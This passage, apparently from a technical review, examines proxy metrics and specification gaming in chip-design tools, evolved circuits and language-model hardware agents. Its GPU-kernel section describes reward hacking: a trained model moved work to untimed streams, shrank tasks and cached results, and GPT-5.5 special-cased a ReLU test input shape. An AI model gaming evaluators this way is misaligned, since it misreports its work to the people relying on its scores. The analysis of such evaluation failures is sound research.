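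Other comparisons are also mixed. Markov quotes the UCSD team's finding that training AlphaChip for longer made some chip metrics worse and others better. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) gave DREAMPlace a better starting layout, which shortened the final wires on BlackParrot by 1.2%. It also shortened the wires on Ariane, but the slowest path got slower.

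The case for gaming is strongest for macro wire length. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared four variants of one placer and found a rank correlation of −0.47 between macro wire length and final wire length, so layouts with shorter macro connections tended to need more wire overall. The paper warns against concluding that longer macro connections would help, and MaskPlace's results support the warning, with 68% more macro wire length than OpenROAD and 15% more final wire. Still, *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) gives a plausible reason why minimizing the wire length estimate could lengthen the final wires, which is that the resulting positions can force the router into detours. Its placer accounts for routability and the flow of data between blocks and never optimizes wire length, yet its wires became shorter. On all eight designs tested, it also had the best timing of the methods whose layouts followed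 all the manufacturer's rules.

The evidence on AlphaChip shows a gap between the proxy and actual chip quality, and some wasted effort on congestion, but no clear gaming. Gaming is likely for macro wire length, but it is unproven because nobody has varied the optimization strength while holding everything else fixed.

In either case, the timing analysis after routing exposes the bad layouts, and the designer has to try again. Researchers who stop at the proxy don't get this check. In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl held a macro placement contest that ranked entries by average proxy cost. The winning team reached 0.9507 without overlaps, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. The contest used the old IBM circuits, whose files lack the data for a full PPA calculation, so the score can't show whether the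 winning layouts would make better chips. *See it to Place it* did take its layouts for four designs through routing, and one run failed to route.

The obvious remedy is a proxy closer to the final result. *PPAPlace* trains a neural network to predict PPA from a placement. The training data comes from layouts after global routing, the stage the paper found to be the best compromise between accuracy and computing time. The placer then moves macros in the direction the network predicts will improve the chip. This puts timing into the objective, but, as with ASCENT's predictor, the optimizer may exploit the network's errors.

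## Circuit simulators, evolved circuits and the exploitation of models

Digital placers rely on proxies because they have to score millions of layouts. Analog circuits process continuously varying voltages instead of zeros and ones. They usually come in blocks of a few dozen devices, which is small enough for a design tool to simulate how each candidate would behave. But a simulator is also a model, and an optimizer can exploit its errors.

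### How a tool designs an analog circuit

Suppose an engineer needs an amplifier with a certain gain that uses less than 10 milliwatts. In sizing, the simpler form of automation, the engineer chooses the topology (the devices and how they connect), and the optimizer picks the width and length of each transistor and the values of the other components. In structural synthesis, the optimizer also chooses the topology. In both cases, a simulator such as SPICE, the standard program, calculates each candidate circuit's voltages and currents, and the objective function turns them into a score.

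Many early sizing tools evaluated designs with simplified equations instead of a simulator, and someone had to derive those equations for each topology. MAELSTROM (1999) and ANACONDA (2000), two research tools from Carnegie Mellon University, ran the designers' own simulator on every candidate, so a design could no longer look good in the equations and bad in the simulator. But the simulator's own errors remained, and an engineer who checks the finished design in the same simulator won't see them.

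### Scheible's optimization horizon

The analog parts of a mixed chip typically provide a few percent of its functions but often take more than 90% of the design effort, because people still do most of the work by hand. Scheible blames the models that optimizers use. The best design according to a model need not be the best real design, as the heap of overlapping cells shows, and for analog circuits this gap is hard to close. Scheible summarizes the problem as

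Q_real = E · M

Q_real is the quality of the real design. M is the model's complexity, meaning how much of the real problem it includes. E is the efficiency of the search, which depends on how fast the program can score candidates and how few it needs to try. Candidates take longer to score with a more detailed model, so E falls as M rises, and the product of M and E has a limit, which Scheible calls the "optimization horizon".

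Simulators can predict how digital designs will behave because engineers have simplified the circuits themselves. A logic gate only has to produce a voltage that is clearly high or clearly low, and the clock cycle is long enough for that voltage to settle. Small disturbances don't change the result, so a simple model leaves out little that matters.

In an analog circuit, every disturbance changes the signal. Temperatures on a chip can vary by more than 100 degrees, manufacturing changes the devices' properties by double-digit percentages, and neighbouring parts interfere with each other through the silicon and the wires. Experienced designers allow for these effects using knowledge they have often never written down. An optimizer needs that knowledge as explicit constraints, and listing them can take so long that designers don't use the tool. Scheible concludes that practical analog designs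 must meet requirements beyond those given to the optimizer, and favours scripts that replay an expert's design steps, possibly combined with optimization.

Scheible defines no units for E or M, so the formula can't be used to calculate where the horizon lies or how quickly faster computers will move it. Scheible also mentions experts who think that optimizers could design analog circuits in theory, but that building a good enough model is practically impossible. If they are right, a tool that could learn the unwritten constraints might overcome much of the difficulty.

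### Why search selects for errors

An optimizer can find a model's errors without looking for them. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If all the candidates are equally good, the one with the largest positive error gets the highest score. The winner's expected error is about 2.5 among 100 candidates and 3.9 among 10,000.

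Real candidates differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real:

| Candidates | Winner's expected error, all equally good | Winner's expected error, quality varies | Winner's expected true advantage, quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

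In this case a longer search is still worthwhile because it finds a better design, even though that design falls further short of what users expected from its score.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one design in 10,000 triggers a simulator flaw that adds 20 to its score, and that such designs don't work. A search of 100 random candidates has a 1% chance of including one, so it nearly always returns a working design. A search of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A search of 100 million will include about 10,000 of them, and one will almost certainly get the top score, so in this case a longer search makes the result worse. An optimizer that learns from its scores may find a flawed design sooner than random sampling would, because it concentrates its search where scores are high.

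### Why industry didn't adopt evolved circuits

Genetic programming is a method of structural synthesis that keeps a population of candidate designs, discards those with low scores and makes new ones by mutating and recombining the rest. By 2003 John Koza's group had used it to evolve several analog circuits of patent quality. But McConaghy and Gielen report in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005) that nobody in industry was using it to choose topologies.

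One obstacle was the simulator, SPICE, which could give wrong results. Its transistor models had known defects, such as abrupt changes where a transistor passes from one operating region to another. Human designers knew about these defects and kept their transistors out of the regions where the models were inadequate, but an evolutionary search runs without this knowledge.

McConaghy and Gielen also describe "cheats", designs that perform well in simulation but prove useless on inspection, for example because nobody could build them. Some of these circuits had too many long, narrow transistors. The remedy was to limit the ratio of width to length, but somebody had to notice the problem, add the rule and run the search again. Structural synthesis offers more opportunities to cheat than sizing, because it searches a far larger space. This is specification gaming in programs meant for practical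 circuit design, although McConaghy and Gielen don't count how often it happened.

Another obstacle was that hand-designed topologies contain protections that a nominal simulation doesn't reward. Suppose an amplifier's gain is the ratio of two resistors, 10,000 and 1,000 ohms. If the factory makes every resistance 15% too high, the gain is still 10, whereas a gain that depended on one resistor would be off by 15%. McConaghy and Gielen put the variation between chips at 10% to 20% and the mismatch within a chip at only 1% to 2%, which is why designers rely on ratios wherever they can. If an optimizer simulates only the ideal circuit, using a ratio doesn't improve a design's score.

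The obvious solution is to simulate the variation too. McConaghy and Gielen estimated the cost for a search of 100 million designs, which they call typical for challenging problems. Each design needs testing under 8 combinations of conditions such as temperature and supply voltage, with 10 random samples of manufacturing variation for each. If one simulation takes a minute and 1,000 one-gigahertz computers share the work, the search takes

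100,000,000 · 8 · 10 · 1 minute / 1,000 = 8 million minutes

or about 15 years. Including the unwanted electrical effects of the layout could make each simulation ten times slower, which gives their headline figure of about 150 years. They call ten samples "optimistic", and larger circuits could take 6 to 600 times longer to simulate.

Computers have become much faster since 2005, but McConaghy and Gielen didn't expect faster computers alone to make the method practical, because each new generation of chips also needs more detailed models. Simulating noise that spreads through the silicon, for example, already took 30 minutes on four processors, 120 times as much computing as their one-minute simulation. They thought cleverer algorithms might still make the method practical.

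They also thought designers would have to trust the results. A mistake in an analog block can force a company to make new manufacturing masks, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so designers prefer topologies that have already worked in several generations of chips. McConaghy, Gielen and their colleagues later built MOJITO (2007), which can choose among thousands of topologies but uses only building blocks that designers already trust. This rules out many bizarre circuits, along with any good idea that needs a new kind of block. The optimizer also chooses the component sizes, so it can still exploit errors in the simulator.

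### Thompson's tone discriminator

Another response to an unreliable simulator is to test every candidate in real hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex that did this with an FPGA. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array of programmable logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

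The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or a few external components, but the circuit had neither. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to measure intervals at least 20,000 times longer than their own delays. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible."

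A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. To score one, a computer loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency. An analog circuit added up the output voltage over each tone t to give a reading i_t. The fitness was proportional to

| k₁ · Σ i_t (1 kHz tones) − k₂ · Σ i_t (10 kHz tones) |

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, whichever was higher.

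The constants k₁ and k₂ differ slightly to correct for a flaw in the measuring circuit. A circuit that merely copies its input is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, these useless circuits got a small positive score and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson noticed this and adjusted the constants until copying the input scored zero. In the terms used for design tools, evolution had exploited a defect in the evaluator.

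The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one essentially copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope except for occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells' outputs at constant values to find which cells the circuit needed. Only 32 were necessary. Some of these had no path to the circuit's output through any wire or logic function, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. One of them passed along other cells' signals, but its own output was connected to nothing, and fixing that output still disrupted the circuit severely. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An ordinary logic synthesizer would have deleted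 their functions as dead logic.

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it into another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. It worked across the range of about 10 °C in which the population had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

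The final circuit solved Thompson's task with an unexpected strategy, not by gaming it. It did distinguish the tones, and Thompson had deliberately allowed it to use any physical effect in the chip. It would fail as a product, because a manufacturer needs a design that works on every chip and the fitness function did not reward that. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, but warned that this might not work.

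### The oscillator search that produced a radio

The second experiment contains a clearer case of gaming. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator made only of transistors.

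The experiment used a circuit board with ten transistors and a matrix of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. A genetic algorithm set the switches, and a converter measured the output frequency. In early trials Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the algorithm had no partial successes to improve. Layzell therefore began to reward the amplitude of any output, even noise.

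The final score started with the output's amplitude. If the frequency was above 60 hertz, a threshold that excluded hum from the 50-hertz mains supply, the circuit earned a bonus that increased as the frequency approached the target. This bonus was scaled by the ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest, so a steady signal earned more. The measurement consisted of 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, or 2 milliseconds in all.

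Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some of the other circuits that scored well weren't stable oscillators. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

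This meets all the conditions for specification gaming. The purpose was to build an oscillator, but the circuits scored well without being oscillators. They exploited the very short test and the reward for amplitude, which Layzell had added to get the search started.

Even the successful oscillators transferred badly. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Simulated versions didn't oscillate, although the simulation included all the stray capacitance that Layzell expected in the real circuit. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. In earlier experiments, some circuits were grounded through the oscilloscope measuring them and failed when Layzell unplugged it.

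Thompson's and Layzell's circuits came from research experiments, not commercial EDA. Commercial digital tools combine tested cells according to rules that keep the circuit close to its model, and their optimizers don't score live circuits. The experiments show what can happen without those restrictions. Both searches produced circuits that used physical effects the experimenters hadn't planned for, and in Layzell's case some of those effects came from outside the circuit. But this isn't evidence of a world-directed goal. The radio circuits depended on the computers next to them, but the score measured only the output voltage, so the search didn't favour any state of those computers.

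### Strange radio circuits that worked

Recent work on radio-frequency chips shows that an optimizer can produce a strange design without gaming the simulator. These chips contain passive structures, which are patterns of metal that filter, combine or match signals without amplifying them. Engineers traditionally pick a familiar shape, such as a spiral or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the desired behaviour and an optimizer works out the shape. In a common version, the optimizer chooses which squares of a grid to fill with metal, and the resulting patterns look like QR codes.

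Karahan, Liu and Sengupta used a neural network to speed up this search in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), and designed the metal structures together with the amplifiers that use them. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues applied a similar method to a circuit-board filter in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (2026). Their grid of 13 by 13 tiles allows 2¹⁶⁹ layouts, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰. They simulated 100,000 random layouts, rotated and mirrored them to get 400,000, and trained a neural network to predict a layout's electrical behaviour. A genetic algorithm then searched for a layout with the right predicted behaviour.

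Gaming could easily occur in this set-up, because the network's average error was 3.2% and the genetic algorithm could have found layouts that the network overrated. But when Zhou and colleagues built the chosen filter, its measured behaviour closely matched a full simulation. The filter let through signals up to 7 gigahertz and blocked at least 99% of the power above 9.5 gigahertz.

They also measured the electric field just above the metal to see how the filter worked. Signals that passed through the filter followed a continuous path of tiles from input to output, much as they would along an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off frequency, waves built up much as they do in a conventional coupled-line filter. Although the layout looked strange, the optimizer seems to have arrived at some familiar design principles that nobody had supplied.

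Other groups have built whole amplifiers. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, used a tiled structure to combine the outputs of an amplifier's transistors. Their prototype had a measured peak efficiency of 51% to 63% between 1.9 and 2.5 gigahertz. The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes a program that evolves the topology and dimensions of an amplifier's matching networks, then turns them into a layout that a factory can make. The team used it to build a 10-watt amplifier for 3.2 to 4.3 gigahertz. This partly answers McConaghy and Gielen's doubts about evolved topologies, although the program evolves only the passive networks and not the arrangement of the transistors.

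The choice of passive structures probably explains much of the success. They contain no transistors, so simulating them doesn't require SPICE's most troublesome models, and solvers can accurately calculate the fields around a piece of metal. The optimizer still needs rules about what a factory can make. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) points out that changing tiles freely can break necessary connections or violate manufacturing constraints, and that an earlier search method had to repair its layouts for this reason. Published results may also overstate the method's success rate, since researchers have more reason to publish a working prototype than a failed one.

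The layouts are still hard for people to understand and debug. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as text, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe an equivalent circuit and predict its behaviour. The model read the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. Its predictions for the evolved designs followed the right pattern but placed features at frequencies about 16% too low. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40-gigahertz designs.

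Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven evolved designs that had missed their specifications. The model could change at most twelve of each layout's 324 tiles and had five simulations to test its changes. It improved all seven designs and brought five within specification, according to the electromagnetic simulator that scored the repairs.

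## Language-model agents that write and optimize hardware

Zhou and Sengupta's language model could make only small repairs to existing layouts. Other recent systems give a language model much more freedom. A design agent reads a specification, writes RTL, runs the EDA tools, reads their reports and tries again. Unlike a placer, such an agent may also be able to edit the testbench, the timing constraints or the script that computes its score, depending on the permissions it has been given.

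Those permissions vary widely. The model in ChipSeek only writes code. RTLScout's agent can also edit files and request an evaluation, and Design Conductor has access to a full command line. In a project at NVIDIA, agents rewrote the synthesis program ABC itself.

### ChipSeek's layered rewards

*ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to write Verilog. The model receives a description of a circuit and returns code, which a fixed series of tools then scores. A compiler checks the syntax, a testbench checks the function, and Yosys and OpenROAD check that the design can be turned into real gates. If the code passes these checks, the tools measure its power, delay and area. Code that fails at one stage gets no reward from the later ones, so a circuit that gives wrong answers gets no reward for being small.

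The reward for area is the reference design's area divided by the new design's, and the rewards for power and delay are calculated the same way. If the reference takes up 100 square micrometres and the new design 80, the reward is 1.25. A nearly empty circuit of 1 square micrometre would get a reward of 100 if it passed the testbench. The training method limits the effect of such an extreme reward by comparing eight answers to the same prompt and measuring how many standard deviations each reward lies from their average. No reward can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however large it is, but training would still favour the nearly empty circuit over the other seven answers.

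A lot therefore depends on the testbenches, which GPT-5 wrote with instructions to include at least ten test cases. One of the paper's example circuits is a barrel shifter, which moves the bits of an 8-bit number by an amount set by a 3-bit signal. It has 2,048 possible inputs, so ten cases would cover about 0.5% of them, and a shifter that got a few of the others wrong could pass.

Chen and colleagues report no cheating. When they removed the reward for correct function, the share of designs that worked at the first attempt fell from 71% to 57%. This drop is consistent with the model leaving out functions to save area, but a model that isn't rewarded for correctness may also just make more mistakes.

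Trained with all the rewards, the best version of ChipSeek solved 84% of the tasks in a standard benchmark within five attempts, compared with 57% for the same model before training. The product of energy, delay and area for its designs was on average 12% lower than for the benchmark's expert-written designs. ChipSeek kept its advantage with other cell libraries and a commercial synthesis tool, so the model had probably not just learned the quirks of one tool.

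The barrel shifter also shows that this kind of evaluator can't detect when a design departs from a required structure. The task description said to build the shifter from small two-way switches. The model instead described the shifting in a few lines and left the structure to the synthesizer, which made the circuit 13.3% smaller. Chen and colleagues rightly count this as a success, since only the outputs mattered. If the structure had mattered, as it does for three redundant registers, the testbench would still have passed the design.

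### RTLScout and exhaustive testing

*RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent improve the same design over many steps. The agent can read and edit files and call a single evaluation tool, but has no command line. The tool simulates the design, measures its area and delay, and returns the number of failed checks and the slowest path. The system saves a design only if it passes every check and beats the best one so far. At the end of each run, another model call records what worked and what didn't, and later runs start with those notes.

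The main task was to optimize a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each evaluation tested 18.9 million of the roughly 4.3 billion possible input pairs, or 0.44%, so an agent could in principle save area by mishandling a case outside that sample. Arnold and colleagues ruled this out for the best multipliers they report by simulating the final gates on all 4.3 billion pairs. The smallest multiplier was 34% smaller than the starting design, and another was 38% faster. The whole process cost about $65.

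Proving a circuit correct by testing every input soon becomes impossible as circuits grow. A 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, so the team tested each candidate on 16 million of them. For most of the smaller benchmark circuits, which included control logic, they used equivalence checking instead.

The large number of tests also discourages the familiar cheat of storing the expected answers and looking them up. A program can often look up answers faster than it can calculate them, but a circuit needs gates to store them, so a multiplier that memorized 18.9 million products would be enormous. An area score would instead reward cheating by leaving out a function, because that makes the circuit smaller.

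### Design Conductor builds a processor

The company Verkor gave its agent much more freedom. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) started it with a 219-word document that asked for a simple processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The processor was to run at 1.6 gigahertz, need at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The agent could use a command line, edit files and start other agents. Twelve hours later, it had produced layouts for several versions of the processor.

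The agent began by writing a design proposal and reviewing it. Then it coded the modules one by one, each with its own testbench. To test the whole processor, it ran programs on its design and on Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V, and compared the registers and memory accesses. In one test, the third value written to a register was wrong. The agent traced the signals and found that the processor was executing an instruction that it should have skipped after a jump. After the design passed its tests, the agent used OpenROAD's timing reports to make it faster.

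The best version reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the target, with a CoreMark score similar to that of a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so it isn't a manufactured chip.

Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built processors that handled branches much worse. A processor that runs at 1.6 gigahertz but needs two cycles per instruction executes 0.8 billion instructions per second, while one at 1.48 gigahertz that needs 1.5 cycles executes 0.99 billion. An agent that pursues only a higher clock rate can therefore end up with a slower processor. The document also called for a high CoreMark score, and the slower processors would have scored badly, so this isn't clearly specification gaming. Once the limit was in the document, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked that its processor met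 the limit.

The agent therefore wrote both the design and most of the tests. Spike was an independent reference, but the agent had a command line and could have weakened the comparison with Spike or picked easy test programs. Krishna and colleagues report no such behaviour.

In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an improved system larger jobs. In the largest, which took 80 hours, the agent started from a research paper on compressing the data that language models keep in memory, designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA.

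Correctness was harder to judge for the accelerator than for the processor. To save hardware, the agent used 16-bit arithmetic wherever it could, so the results differed slightly from those of the software reference. Each difference had to be investigated, because it could be harmless rounding or a bug. Most were reasonable compromises, but one came from an error in the unit that calculates exponentials. The agent also had too few computers to simulate the complete language model with a context longer than 64 tokens (words or parts of words), though the team would have liked to try 32,000.

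The users had told the agent not to handle error conditions, so it was allowed to leave out that logic. An agent that left it out without permission would save the same chip area, and only a test of those conditions would reveal the omission. People may struggle to find such omissions, since *Design Conductor 2.0* names human review as the main bottleneck.

### Agents that rewrite the optimizer

Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, had agents improve the design tool ABC rather than a circuit. Their version of ABC has 1.2 million lines of code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already used language models to improve programs by repeatedly rewriting them, but on pieces of at most a few hundred lines.

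Three agents write the code. One works on the choice of synthesis commands, one on the rules for simplifying logic and one on the mapping to cells, and each may edit only its own directories. A fourth agent plans what to change next. After every change, the system compiles ABC and uses it to synthesize a set of benchmark circuits. An equivalence checker then proves whether each result computes the same function as the original circuit. If any result does not, the system rejects the change before measuring area or speed. Otherwise it keeps improvements and normally undoes changes that made the results worse. One cycle takes two to three hours on 87 computers. People step in only after more than ten failures in a row.

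The final version reduced the product of area and delay by about 8.3% on average. Yu and Ren measured this on the same benchmark families that had guided the changes, so the gain on other circuits may be smaller.

Equivalence checking matters because a single wrong rule can corrupt a circuit while making it look better. Yu and Ren report that when the agents tried entirely new algorithms, the code often crashed or contained subtle functional errors that the agents couldn't fix. These errors were probably unintentional, but if one had happened to shrink the circuits, a system that selected code only for circuit area and delay would have kept it and built on it.

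The check proves that the new ABC handled the benchmark circuits correctly, but not that it will handle other circuits correctly. The checker is also a command within ABC, the program that the agents were rewriting, and Yu and Ren don't say whether they ran it from an unmodified copy. If one of the rules that restrict the agents keeps blocking useful edits, the planning agent may propose relaxing it, within overall safety limits.

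| System | What the model can do | What judges correctness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipSeek | Write code | Testbenches written by GPT-5 during training | 84% of benchmark tasks solved within five attempts |
| RTLScout | Edit files, request evaluations | 18.9 million test cases, then all 4.3 billion for the best multipliers | Multipliers up to 34% smaller or 38% faster |
| Design Conductor | Use a command line, edit files, start other agents | The agent's own tests, with Spike as the reference | Processor layout in 12 hours |
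| Self-evolved ABC | Edit parts of the synthesizer | Equivalence checking on benchmark circuits | 8.3% lower product of area and delay |

### A change that looked good for 237 rounds

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, report that a short test would have misled their agents. People set the goals and approved the work, while the agents turned a basic processor into one that can start three instructions at once and run them out of order. Simulating a full run of CoreMark took almost four hours, so the agents also used a short ten-round test.

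One change to the processor's prediction logic reduced the number of clock cycles in the quick test. The agents then ran 8,000 rounds on an FPGA board, which took about 25 minutes including the time to prepare the design. The changed processor was 2.6% better than the old one through round 237, but it slowed down in round 238 and never recovered, so it needed 9.98% more cycles over the full run. It slowed down because the predictor had learned to delay a certain memory access, and the delay prevented it from learning otherwise.

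The agent in charge of the change rejected it because of the board's results, and another agent later found the cause. The quick test was a proxy that left out slow changes in the processor's state. Nothing suggests that an agent exploited this, but an optimizer that relied on the quick test would have adopted the slower processor.

### Why the hardware papers report no cheating

None of these five groups reports that an agent cheated, but their evaluators may have left little opportunity for this. An agent gains nothing from a circuit that works on only a few examples if the circuit is checked for equivalence after every step or run on 18.9 million test cases.

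Cheating may also have occurred without anyone noticing. The papers mostly report average scores and don't describe a systematic search for designs that passed for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues' testbenches were probably the easiest to fool, and probably nobody read every answer, since there were thousands of training examples. Verkor also has a commercial reason to emphasize its agent's successes.

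A third possibility is that language models don't look for such shortcuts, but this is hard to reconcile with what they do when writing software for graphics processors.

### Reward hacking in GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run, so researchers train language models to write them. KernelBench, a common benchmark, has 250 tasks. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, provided their outputs agree within a small tolerance.

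The agent's objective is similar to a chip design tool's, which is to do the same calculation in less time. But the evaluator tests a few inputs and measures the running time, while a chip designer can often prove that two circuits are equivalent and calculate the delay of every path.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, and it learned to exploit how they were timed. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. The model created extra streams and moved the work there, so the timer stopped before the calculation had finished. Of the 250 programs it produced, 82 did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the actual computation was no faster.

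The model also reduced the size of the task, for example by processing fewer items at once than required. Another trick was to store results and return them when new data arrived at the same memory address, which sometimes passed the correctness check because the old answer was close enough to the new one. GitHub users found a third trick, in which the program returned an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after timing had ended.

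*CUDA-L1* reports that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop the timing exploit. The team changed the timer to wait for all streams and added a check that the output is real data. When a score jumps, a second model inspects the code using a database of known tricks. The training also limits how much any unusually high score can count. With these measures, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

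Models can also produce such hacks without being trained on the benchmark's score. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the same tasks and asked for code in a single reply. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test input was a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned any input of exactly this shape unchanged, which is the right answer when no number is negative, and ran a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape. The program scored a 374-fold speedup.

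Because of that second branch, testing the program on tables of other sizes would not have exposed the trick. Zhang and colleagues kept the shape the same and multiplied the input values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative inputs exposed it. For 14% of the tasks, at least one model had written a program that passed the ordinary test but failed one of these. That figure includes unintended numerical errors as well as hacks.

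Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU program deliberate reward hacking. The program matches the test's shape exactly, so an accident is very unlikely. However, the prompt normally included the code that generated the test inputs, which showed that they would all be positive. A synthesizer given the constraint that an input is never negative would also remove the ReLU logic, and this would not be considered cheating. But here the task was to implement ReLU, and the program returns wrong answers for an ordinary table of that size.

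Even the hidden tests missed some hacks. Two language models inspected the 453 programs that still beat the reference, and a manual review confirmed four hacks. When the team removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated those programs again, the hacks disappeared.

These tricks manipulated the measurement from inside the submitted program. They are strong evidence of specification gaming and show that language models can find loopholes in how the evaluator works. They aren't evidence of a world-directed goal, since nothing in the programs was aimed at any result beyond passing the test quickly.

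### The same tricks in a circuit

A ReLU circuit for signed 16-bit numbers needs about fifteen AND gates and an inverter, which force the output to zero when the sign bit is 1. A cheating design would replace them with plain wires, which would take up almost no area and have almost no delay.

A testbench that uses only positive numbers would pass the faulty circuit. So would timing analysis and layout checks, because the circuit has no timing or physical faults. Equivalence checking against a trusted description would immediately find a counterexample, such as −1, for which the output should be 0. Testing all 65,536 inputs would also catch the error. Ten inputs drawn at random from the whole range would catch it 99.9% of the time, since half the range is negative.

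Random tests are much worse at finding rare faults. If a circuit fails on one input in 4.3 billion, 100,000 random tests have a 0.002% chance of finding the fault. An equivalence checker doesn't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

| Trick in GPU software | Version in a circuit | What would catch it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping ReLU when the test inputs are positive | Wires in place of the logic for negative numbers | Equivalence checking against trusted RTL | A testbench with only positive numbers |
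| Moving work to a stream that the timer ignores | Declaring a slow path false | Constraints that the agent can't edit | Timing analysis with the agent's own constraints |
| Shrinking the task | Calculating with fewer bits than required | Equivalence checking, or trying every input | Tests that allow a generous error |

Equivalence checking offers much less protection when the agent also writes the RTL description. Design Conductor started from a document in English, so a proof that its gates match its RTL would show only that the tools had translated the agent's code correctly. It would not reveal a function missing from the RTL. Spike provided an independent check for the processor because other people had already written down what RISC-V instructions should do, but a completely new design has no such reference.

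Approximate arithmetic causes a similar problem. *Design Conductor 2.0* allowed its accelerator's results to differ slightly from the software's, so an exact proof of equivalence would fail even for a good design. Its evaluator had to accept some errors and reject others, much as KernelBench does.

Some shortcuts should pass a correctness check. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. A program that returns zeros without calculating anything is therefore correct, and it can appear 30 to 200 times faster. An equivalence checker would accept the corresponding circuit, and a good synthesizer would try to produce it. The fault lies with whoever set the tasks, so the team removed all three from the benchmark.

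### Agents from the tool vendors

All three of the largest EDA vendors now offer agents, as one would expect if markets push tools in that direction. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, summarize what the companies say about them in press releases and product briefs:

- Synopsys describes a workflow for its AgentEngineer that writes RTL from a specification, generates testbenches for the individual blocks and runs verification tools repeatedly.
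- Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent writes and tests RTL, looks for the causes of failures and repairs the code. A second product, AgentStack, coordinates agents for layout, analog design and other work.
- Siemens offers the Questa One Agentic Toolkit, which covers work on RTL from writing the code to signing it off, including checks of clock crossings. Its Fuse EDA AI Agent coordinates several agents and tools, up to the final checks before manufacture.

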